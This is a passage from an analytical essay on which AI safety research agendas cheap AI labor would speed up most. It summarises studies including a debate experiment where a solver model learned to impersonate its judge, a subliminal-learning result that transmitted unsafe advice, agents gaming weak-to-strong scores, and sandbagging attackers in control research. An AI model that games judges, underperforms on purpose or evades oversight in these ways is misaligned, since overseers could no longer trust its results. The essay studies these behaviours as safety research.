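| Theory | 4.04 | 2.67 |

Under the geometric mean, the order stays the same but theory falls much further behind, with evaluations scoring twice as high as theory instead of about one and a half times as high. The geometric mean has its own weakness, since a guess of 2 on a ten-point scale doesn't mean twice as much as a guess of 1. Using only each agenda's lowest score would be useless, because four of the five would tie at 1 on the risk of scheming.

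The order at the top is less secure. Evaluations rank first despite having the second-lowest score for verification. If verification had twice the weight, control would lead evaluations by 5.46 to 5.41, and theory would still be last.

In response to the forecast, Ben West suggested adding a factor for work where quantity matters more than quality. Control researchers, for example, can use a large collection of attempts to insert a back door into software, even if the attempts would fool only amateurs. The author agreed that this helps control, and thought it helps evaluations too.

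Another reader expected safety research to keep an advantage because many safety questions will still allow short tests, whereas testing whether a new model is more capable may take a week once models can do a week's work. Chen and colleagues, however, expect harder alignment failures to appear only during agentic work that lasts days, and worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capabilities. Both could be right about different agendas, since testing a jailbreak takes minutes but testing for slow sabotage takes longer.

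### Who would pay for the labor, and what they should use it for

A simpler ranking from May 2026 is based on two factors, feedback quality and the economic incentive for companies, each scored out of five. Scalable oversight comes first, interpretability second, control third, evaluations sixth and agent foundations last. The two rankings agree about theory but disagree sharply about evaluations and oversight, partly because the May ranking assumes an AI with superhuman coding and reasoning and concerns which fields could then run with almost no people.

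The May order puts scalable oversight first, with eight points out of ten, even though interpretability has nine. Oversight comes first because no one can safely automate the other fields without it. That is a good reason to want faster oversight research, but it isn't evidence that the research will be easy to speed up.

Economic incentives also matter less once labor is cheap. At the $4 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, 10,000 agent-hours would cost $40,000, which a small theory group could raise even if no AI company were interested in its work. Incentives still matter a great deal for experiments that need a company's processors or unreleased models.

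A separate proposal lists five criteria for choosing which research to hand to AI. Three overlap with questions discussed earlier: whether the results could look good without being right, whether many agents could work in parallel, and whether the problem divides into short tasks. The other two are how directly the work leads toward aligning superintelligence and whether AI companies can see its value.

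The fourth criterion counts against problems that are harder than necessary. To prevent scheming, for instance, researchers could try to make a model robust against every hostile input, or they could use interpretability to find the parts of the model that hold its objectives and make only those robust. If AI sped up both projects equally, the second would probably finish much sooner. Worst-case ELK might look harder than necessary, but Christiano and colleagues chose the worst case because they feared that an easier solution would soon stop working.

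The last criterion is more of a political constraint. Companies will probably direct much of the AI labor at first, and they are unlikely to use it for a mathematical theory that their own staff can't assess. A theory group might get more help by choosing a closely related problem that a company's researchers understand, even if it isn't the group's first choice.

### An estimate for each agenda

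These rankings don't show how much faster each agenda would become. In the estimates below, a small speed-up means less than 1.5 times the current pace, a moderate one 1.5 to 3 times, and a large one more than 3 times. By Amdahl's law, a large speed-up requires agents to take over at least two thirds of the work. The table separates output, such as finished experiments, proofs and papers, from progress toward the agenda's goal. Nobody has measured the speed-up for a whole agenda, so the sizes are judgments from the available evidence.

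| Agenda | Work AI labor would take over | Input that would bind next | More output | More progress | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety post-training | Devising training methods and testing them on benchmarks | Compute for long runs; new ideas for failures without benchmarks | Large | Large for known failures, small for unknown ones | Fairly strong |
| AI control | Writing attacks and testing safeguards against them | Access to companies' models and systems | Large | Moderate | Weak |
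| Evaluations and red teaming | Writing, running and grading tests | New ideas about what to measure; model access | Large | Moderate | Weak |
| Model organisms | Creating training data and training flawed models | New ideas for telling whether the flaws are realistic | Large | Moderate | Weak |
| Interpretability | Running standard experiments and explaining parts of models | New ideas for checking explanations; compute for large models | Large | Moderate for practical tools, small for complete explanations | Moderate |
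| Scalable oversight | Improving training methods and building debate systems | Human data; new ideas | Large | Moderate | Strong for one small task, weak elsewhere |
| Alignment theory | Finding proofs, counterexamples and related literature | New ideas | Moderate | Small, or moderate if AI also helps with concepts | Strong for proofs, weak for concepts |

### Safety post-training

In the January forecast, post-training to make models more capable scores 6.21, higher than any safety area. It is the closest equivalent to safety post-training, which the forecast doesn't include. Experiments support ranking safety post-training high too, since agents have already improved ten kinds of behavior with very little help.

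Human data is unlikely to be the next shortage. When Claude Sonnet 5 trained the unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, its best solution used simple templates and public datasets to make about 2,400 examples. Chen and colleagues compare this with roughly 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3, an open post-training project, and more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Meta's Llama 2-Chat. The comparison exaggerates the reduction in data, because those projects had much broader aims than fixing ten failures. Still, in the main experiments, 74% of the agents' methods also drew on the target model's own answers.

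Compute would become scarce once agents moved from half-hour training runs to long ones. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster to predict which methods will work, so that a laboratory could use its compute on the most promising ones. This would, in effect, use labor to save compute. It might work well for small variations on known methods, where there are many past results to learn from.

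Failures that no benchmark measures are harder for agents to work on, because they have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. If it worked, the delay between noticing a failure and starting to fix it could become quite short, though a person or an AI system would still have to notice the failure.

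The agents' results may also have depended on what they could read. In one sycophancy experiment, removing the initial literature survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. In another, preventing agents from reading one another's findings cut it from 23.3% to 17.1%. This evidence is weak, because each figure comes from a single run and the two starting figures differ by six points. If the effect holds up, the January forecast probably gives too little weight to existing papers and code, which count for 0.2 of its total weight of 8.6. Cheap labor would then help established agendas more than new ones.

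### Control, evaluations and model organisms

These three agendas involve a lot of building and testing, which agents do well. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes pipeline automation, where AI carries out a process that people designed, from research automation, where AI also chooses the ideas. It argues that researchers can automate many safety pipelines now, but expresses much more doubt about research automation with current systems.

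In evaluations, once a researcher has decided to test whether a model hides its mistakes, agents can write hundreds of scenarios, run them and grade the answers. Deciding that hidden mistakes matter, and that the scenarios measure them, is a different kind of work. If that decision is wrong, running a hundred times as many scenarios will only measure the wrong thing more precisely. More tests are most useful when it is already clear what to measure, as with jailbreaks.

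In control research, one team typically attacks a set of safeguards and another tries to improve them. Agents could play both sides around the clock. Chen and colleagues suggest using their AARs to improve control methods against a benchmark of sabotaged research code, but did not try it. The benefit would depend on whether the attacks resemble those of the model a company needs to control. An attacking agent that secretly held back would make the safeguards look better than they are. A method that works in a simulated office also has to fit the company's real systems, which outsiders rarely see.

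Model organisms research includes many tasks that a person can specify in an afternoon. *takes on automating alignment*, an essay from April 2026, describes a project to test whether certain reinforcement learning environments cause emergent misalignment. It proposes that a person spend a few hours on the design and a model then use a billion tokens to build environments, which would cost about as much as the person's time. More environments would strengthen the evidence whether the answer was yes or no. The essay also proposes scoring data-filtering methods by how much misalignment they remove per training example discarded, which would give agents a number to improve.

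One early example of agents finding something new comes from a neighboring area. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that proposes, tests and revises hypotheses about how models work. The system extended earlier research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from apparently unrelated data. The agents trained a teacher model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only its safe answers, and trained a student on them. The student then gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of questions that combined text and images, compared with 20.3% before training and 18.3% for a student whose teacher was normal.

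That result would matter to anyone who relies on filtering bad examples out of training data. But people had already discovered the basic effect, and they still set the system's aims and evaluation criteria, so the result is better evidence that agents can extend a model-organism project than that they can start a new line of research. Researchers would also need to test whether the effect occurs when nobody has deliberately trained the teacher to be unsafe.

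### Interpretability

Interpretability has more direct evidence than most agendas, and it clearly shows that output can grow faster than progress. Researchers can now partly automate the search for a circuit, the group of components responsible for a behavior, but explaining what each component does still takes a lot of human work.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small circuits whose correct explanations were known from how they were built. The agents had to choose one of five roles for each of 163 components, describe the component in words, and work out what the whole circuit did. The best model for each measure chose the right role 79% of the time and identified the circuit's task 83% of the time. The role score is useful but less impressive than it sounds, because 44% of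 the components had the same role. The written descriptions scored no more than 0.59 out of 1.

The stronger models usually started with reasonable hypotheses. They more often went wrong later, when they planned an incomplete test, wrote code that failed or left a hypothesis unresolved. Better coding agents should fix some of these errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of ten components in a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinarily trained model.

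For most real circuits, nobody has a reliable explanation to compare an agent's with. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) compared agents' explanations with human experts' on six published tasks. The agents did fairly well, but on at least one task the underlying model seemed to have memorized the published result. Some of the experts' explanations were also doubtful. For example, the experts had described one component as attending to the previous word, but in a test of 150 passages that word received the most attention only 42% of the time.

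The agents designed their own experiments and used tools about 14 times per component, but did no better overall than a model that received a fixed set of results and answered once. The extra work may have added little, or comparison with published answers may be too crude to detect an improvement. Haklay and colleagues give good reason to suspect the second explanation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no widely accepted standard for evaluating interpretability methods. It describes how one team explained the way small networks learn certain algebraic operations, a second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both were incomplete. The first explanation would have counted as a finished result, and with cheap AI labor, hundreds of similar ones could have appeared before anyone noticed what they all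 left out.

Partial coverage causes a similar problem. Suppose a team examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no sign of deception. Agents could double that to 60%, but the other 40% could still contain deception. A team trying to rule out deception might therefore get most of the value only near the end, while covering the right 5% could be enough for a team that wants a cheap lie detector. So cheap labor would probably help practical tools more than attempts at complete explanation.

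Compute would also limit the more ambitious work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that training one kind of simplified stand-in for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of processor-hours, and that the method is not yet feasible for frontier models. The survey also reports that current tools for reading model internals gave agents no clear advantage over questioning the model. More agents with the same tools may therefore produce many explanations without making models much safer.

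### Scalable oversight and theory

Agents have already produced large gains on weak-to-strong training. *takes on automating alignment* suggests that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. If so, the human researchers were limited mainly by how many experiments they could run, and cheap AI labor can increase that number.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores that revealed almost nothing about how people could supervise a stronger AI. In mathematics, they used the most common answer to a problem, which was often correct. In programming, they grouped solutions by the model that had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Both tricks let them label examples without using the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on the chat task, which was harder to exploit.

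Oversight research could become several times faster where a good score exists. Debate trials would speed up less because they need human judges, and the obfuscated arguments problem still needs a new idea. The estimate for the whole agenda is therefore moderate.

Theory would probably gain least from agents that only carry out specified work. Such agents saved just nine days in the earlier 100-day theoretical project. Easily produced proofs and counterexamples could help more if a group's plan depends on a few precise conjectures. Doubling the speed of conceptual work would save 45 of the 100 days, but nobody has shown that AI can provide that speedup.

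Theory could also gain indirectly. Wen and colleagues point out that hours researchers spend on well-specified problems are hours not spent on vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgment. Suppose 90 researchers work on experiments and 10 on theory. If agents freed a third of the experimenters' time and a third of the freed time went to theory, the human hours spent on theory would double. The January forecast leaves out such moves between fields, so it may underestimate how much cheap labor would help theory.

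Doubling the hours spent on theory would less than double its progress. If progress rose with the square root of effort, theory would move about 1.4 times as fast. The gain would be smaller at first, because people who are good at training models would need time to learn the mathematics. Some of them might be more useful writing detailed research proposals, as the forecast recommends, so that agents have less to work out.

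## Why do researchers classify the same agenda differently?

The forecasts from January and May 2026 both put theory last, but they disagree widely about interpretability. For how easily researchers can tell success from failure, the January forecast gives interpretability 3.88 out of 10, and the May ranking gives it 5 out of 5. One author might simply be more optimistic than the other. To check, the table puts all their feedback scores on one scale, where 0% is the lowest possible score and 100% the highest:

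| Agenda | January forecast | May ranking | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 32% | 100% | 68 |
| Scalable oversight | 32% | 50% | 18 |
| AI control | 38% | 50% | 12 |
| Evaluations | 29% | 25% | 4 |
| Theory (agent foundations in May) | 4% | 0% | 4 |

The researchers gave similar scores to evaluations and theory, so a difference in general optimism can't explain their 68-point gap on interpretability. They were apparently scoring different activities under that heading.

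### Steering a model and understanding it

The May author gives interpretability the top rating because researchers can easily check steering (changing a model's internal activity to change its behavior) by looking at the model's answers. The author adds that completely new methods would probably still need human insight. The January forecast used a broader criterion, whether it is clear when the field has made progress, and much of the field's work aims to explain how models work.

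Suppose researchers strengthen a feature they have labeled "honesty", and the model's rate of lying falls from 30% to 10%. That is an excellent result for steering, and agents could search for features that do even better. It is much weaker evidence about what the model is doing, because the score would be the same whether the feature represents honesty, represents being watched, or just makes the model say less.

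Some leading researchers have deliberately moved toward goals they can measure. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why his team at Google DeepMind now measures its work on concrete safety-related tasks instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognizes when it is being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Robert Wiblin, summarizing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate agenda, with the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers. A forecaster thinking of this agenda should give a much higher score for feedback than one thinking of reverse-engineering whole models.

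*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay by a critic of this approach, argues that a field can't pursue both goals side by side because the one with a metric takes over. Its example is a kind of tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activity that produced it, and the tool may describe thoughts that the model never had. The warning is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure how much the focus on metrics has displaced work on understanding. The J-lens is a partial counterexample, since researchers looking for unspoken concepts also ended up with a new training method.

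*Prospects for alignment automation* suggests scoring understanding by its usefulness. One AI agent would develop a method for analyzing a model's internals. A second agent would then use the method on tasks the first had never seen, such as predicting whether a jailbreak will work on other requests. The score would count the gain in accuracy and the computation saved, compared with studying only the model's behavior. A trick that worked on only one task would score low. The paper suggests that about 25 tasks might be enough.

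This would let researchers score much of interpretability automatically, but only by redefining it as any method that uses a model's internals and beats methods that don't. The author gives a 15% chance that methods which ignore the internals would win on every task. Automatic scoring also has a gap for scheming, because finding the inputs that bring out a model's worst behavior requires a judge to recognize that behavior. If the judge is another model, heavy optimization would eventually exploit the judge's mistakes.

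### Four descriptions of the same debate experiment

Debate is harder to classify, because people can look at one experiment and see four different shortages. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to play two roles. As the solver, it answered a mathematics problem. As the critic, it attacked the solution. A weaker Gemini model then voted eight times on whether the answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic received the rest. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.)

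Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% when a program checked the answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak instead of falling as training went on.

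An engineer could reasonably say that debate needs more engineering. Africa describes debate as a hard reinforcement learning problem, in which each turn depends on earlier ones and the reward is rare and flawed. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, the critic wrote increasingly long attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Somebody has to find a better way to balance the game, and the extra role makes the training software more complicated.

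The person paying for a larger run might think compute limits debate. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so debate took more steps to reach its best accuracy. Giving the solver and critic separate weights might stop them from interfering with each other's learning, but would double the memory needed.

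A theorist would notice that nobody knows why debate kept the judge accurate, or why the improvement was smaller than with checked answers. More training runs may not explain either result.

The judge could also be the limit. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic learned this slowly, although it could learn to recognize correct solutions itself. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent. But when the solver could reply to the criticism, it was nearly as accurate with a weakened judge as with the normal one. The extra round takes extra compute, so a team with plenty of processors may need a good judge less.

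### How many judges a jury is worth

Kenton and colleagues used an AI judge in place of human judges in their experiment. If the goal is to help people supervise AI, human judges may be scarce both because their time is limited and because few of them are independent.

Theory is encouraging about time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little of a debate a judge has to read. One debater writes down every step of a computation, the other points to a single mistake, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of s steps, the judge needs to read at most

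log₂(s) + 3 bits

A million steps take about 23 bits and a billion about 33. The proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability, so an honest debater can always find the mistake. Real debaters sometimes can't, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Researchers who accept the assumption will think the problem of human time is nearly solved, while those who don't will say that debate still needs a new idea.

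Independence is a bigger problem for AI juries, which Google DeepMind's debate team found too correlated. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.206 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth only 3.5. However many judges with the same correlation a team adds, the total can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 4.9. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2, with a ceiling of about 2.6. These judges compared or classified texts and did not watch debates. Still, the figures show why a team could have a practically unlimited supply of AI judges and remain short of independent judgment. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, changing the model family, the style of the prompt or the training seed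 did not eliminate the shared errors.

Combining judgments may work better with people than with AI judges. When Carro and colleagues combined the judgments of groups of people by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. None of their methods for combining AI judges brought a significant improvement, even with more judges. A team that wants people to judge debates might therefore recruit more of them, while a team that wants to automate oversight completely would need a way to make AI judges make different mistakes from one another, which might require a new idea.

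### Which tasks count, and how much is still to do

People can share a goal and still disagree about which tasks belong to the agenda. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a study of how models exploit their judges, describes how its single author worked with Claude Opus 5.5 and other agents. The author proposed the questions and hypotheses, designed each stage and decided whether to continue. Agents turned the designs into detailed specifications, searched the literature and checked the paper's numbers against saved results. Someone who counts every task here will conclude that AI can already do a large part of oversight research, while someone who thinks of research mainly as choosing questions and designs will say that a person still did it.

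Classifications also depend on the size of the speed-up people have in mind. The January forecast is about when a field will become ten times faster, which by Amdahl's law requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work, while doubling the speed requires only half. A forecaster considering a tenfold speed-up therefore has to account for tasks that could be ignored for a doubling, although the January forecast predicts roughly the same order of fields for any factor from 2 to 30.

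Researchers also confuse the next useful input with everything the agenda will eventually need. Suppose a complete explanation of a model takes 100,000 hours of routine analysis and one new concept, and the team can do most of the analysis without the concept. More hours would speed up the work for the next few years, so the agenda is labor-limited in the sense used here, but the team could not finish without the concept, however many hours it had. Two people who agree on all these facts could still disagree about what interpretability needs, with one saying more hours and the other saying a new concept.

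This may explain an apparent contradiction in Africa's account. He credits the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with saying both that capable people to carry out projects are a key shortage and that the main shortage in alignment is taste about what to pursue. A team could well need both someone to run its current project and better judgment about the next one.

### Will alignment experiments stay short?

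Forecasts also assume different levels of AI capability. *Prospects for alignment automation* assumes agents about as good as research scientists at leading laboratories on well-specified tasks that take a month. Its author expects this to require models that can handle tasks of 40 to 1,000 hours, and expects the length of tasks models can handle to double every 100 to 250 days. Starting from 16 hours, the point above which METR considers its measurements unreliable, this would take about four months to four years. Someone who expects such models within months can call a task ready for automation, while someone thinking of today's agents says it isn't.

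A commenter on *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* argues that many alignment tests will stay short while capabilities tests get longer. Once short tests no longer show whether a new model is better, capabilities researchers will have to speed up the longer tests or find a quicker substitute.

The commenter made exceptions for two groups. Researchers who want to make training or inference cheaper can hold a model's ability fixed and measure the cost. Those working on pretraining already have a good measure in how well the model predicts text, and it takes little compute. The commenter also conceded that the argument is about the quality of feedback, not the length of tasks.

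Another participant asked whether safety researchers simply have more easy discoveries left, but the commenter was making a stronger claim. The natural way to test whether a model behaves well only until it can take over would be to let it gain enough power and watch, which would take a very long time. Nobody can do that safely, so researchers have always had to use substitutes, many of which are quick to run.

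The January scores give a rough idea of how much this matters. If the feedback scores for the three capabilities areas without an exception (post-training, data generation and the software that turns models into agents) all fell to interpretability's 3.88, the average for capabilities would drop from 6.45 to 5.91, still well above the 5.21 for safety. But control and evaluations would overtake both post-training and data generation. The argument could therefore change the order of particular fields without putting safety research ahead overall.

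Its weak point is its reliance on substitute tests. A two-minute test gives researchers frequent feedback, but a model that behaves well for two minutes may behave differently during a week of work. Researchers could end up with many quick results and no good way to connect them to the question they care about.

Expecting better AI can also make human work on theory seem more urgent. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI could take over research that people would need decades to finish, but that people will direct it better if they already understand the subject well. On this view, a few extra months of human work on agent foundations could be valuable even without practical results, because AI would have more understanding to build on.

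### Resources and beliefs about difficulty

Researchers tend to notice whatever their own team lacks. Africa reports that Anthropic said the remaining obstacles to automating its work came from agents having too little context and too few tools. A university group studying the same question might name compute first. Both groups could be right about their own needs, so a claim about what interpretability research needs may be true of only one laboratory.

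Beliefs about the difficulty of alignment are harder to reconcile. Africa notes that Carlsmith thinks people could check safety cases reasonably well by combining independent lines of evidence. If so, laboratories mostly need a lot of ordinary technical evidence, which agents can help produce. Some of the people Africa mentions suspect that this view holds only if aligning a superintelligence doesn't require an argument beyond human ability. If it does, strategic judgment would matter much more. Africa observes that the optimists thought this kind of judgment was mostly unnecessary, and didn't claim that AI could do it. So people can agree about what agents can do and still disagree about whether alignment is labor-limited.

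A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* suggests that people can hardly ever say in advance how the work behind the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and imagines asking Newton or Darwin to do so before either had a theory. If this is true of alignment, a field that funds only work with measurable near-term benefits will miss the research it needs most. But Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, and many other people had no plan and discovered nothing. The examples therefore don't show how to choose which unplanned research to support.

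### Do people join the agendas that need them?

Career choices could also produce some of the disagreement, though this is conjecture. People who are good at running experiments may join agendas that seem to lack mainly experiments, and people who like definitions and proofs may join ones that seem to lack concepts. They would then work mostly with colleagues who see the field the same way. Incentives could also contribute, because a researcher who says that good judgment is scarce implies that people with good judgment deserve funding.

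In at least one case, a forecast influenced a career choice. The May ranking's author was moving into AI safety and leaned toward evaluations, technical governance and building organizations, partly because AI seemed less likely to automate them soon. One person's plans don't show how common this is, and the author was drawn to evaluations because people would still be useful there, not because there was a current shortage of people doing them.

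A survey could separate selection from incentives by asking newcomers what several agendas lack before they choose one, then asking again a year later. If people mostly choose agendas that match their existing views, the differences will already appear in the first survey. If their views move toward whatever favors their new job, incentives or experience must have changed them. Asking each person about an agenda they don't work on would help distinguish the effect of incentives from that of experience.

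### A claim that people could test

"Debate is limited by human judges" is too vague to be wrong. A testable version has to name a goal, a date, an actor, an added input and an expected change. These invented examples each compare two ways of spending the same money:

| Part of the claim | Debate | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make human judges more accurate about unfamiliar subjects | Detect flaws that another team has trained into 20 models |
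| Date | June 30, 2027 | June 30, 2027 |
| Actor | A five-person team that uses a frontier model through a public interface | A five-person university team that uses open models |
| Added input | $50,000 for human judges | $50,000 for AI agents, or 12,500 hours at $4 an hour |
| Expected change | Accuracy at least five points higher than if the team had spent the money on compute | At least two more flaws found than if the team had spent the money on compute |

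The goal in the interpretability example is detection. A second claim could change only the goal, to an explanation that correctly predicts how a model will respond to changes in its internals. Someone could give the first claim an 80% chance and the second 10%. Once the two claims are separated, the January and May forecasts might turn out to agree.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* reports difficulty writing prediction market questions with clear enough criteria for settling them. A pilot interview suggested asking researchers about their last month or last project and avoiding abstract scores from 1 to 10. The author also recommends repeated experiments, because an earlier METR study showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

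One team's result would prove little, since a lucky idea could affect it more than the extra money. If results from similar projects typically vary by as much as the expected change, a comparison needs about 16 projects on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. At $50,000 each, the added inputs for all 32 would cost $1.6 million. A funder could spend less by using projects that take a week or two, but would learn less about research that takes months.

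Claims in this form would settle many arguments about tasks, resources and the next unit of input, because everyone would have to predict the same event. People could still disagree about which goal matters more. A critic of pragmatic interpretability, for example, could accept that agents find more planted flaws and still think the field should be trying to understand models. A result from June 2027 also wouldn't show what a much more capable model will need, or whether success at finding planted flaws carries over to a system that hides its own flaws.

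Disagreements about missing ideas would be the hardest to settle, because nobody can buy more insight to test its effect. People who think worst-case ELK lacks an idea can only predict that nothing money can buy will make much difference by the chosen date. If the date passes without progress, others can still say that the problem needed more time or labor.
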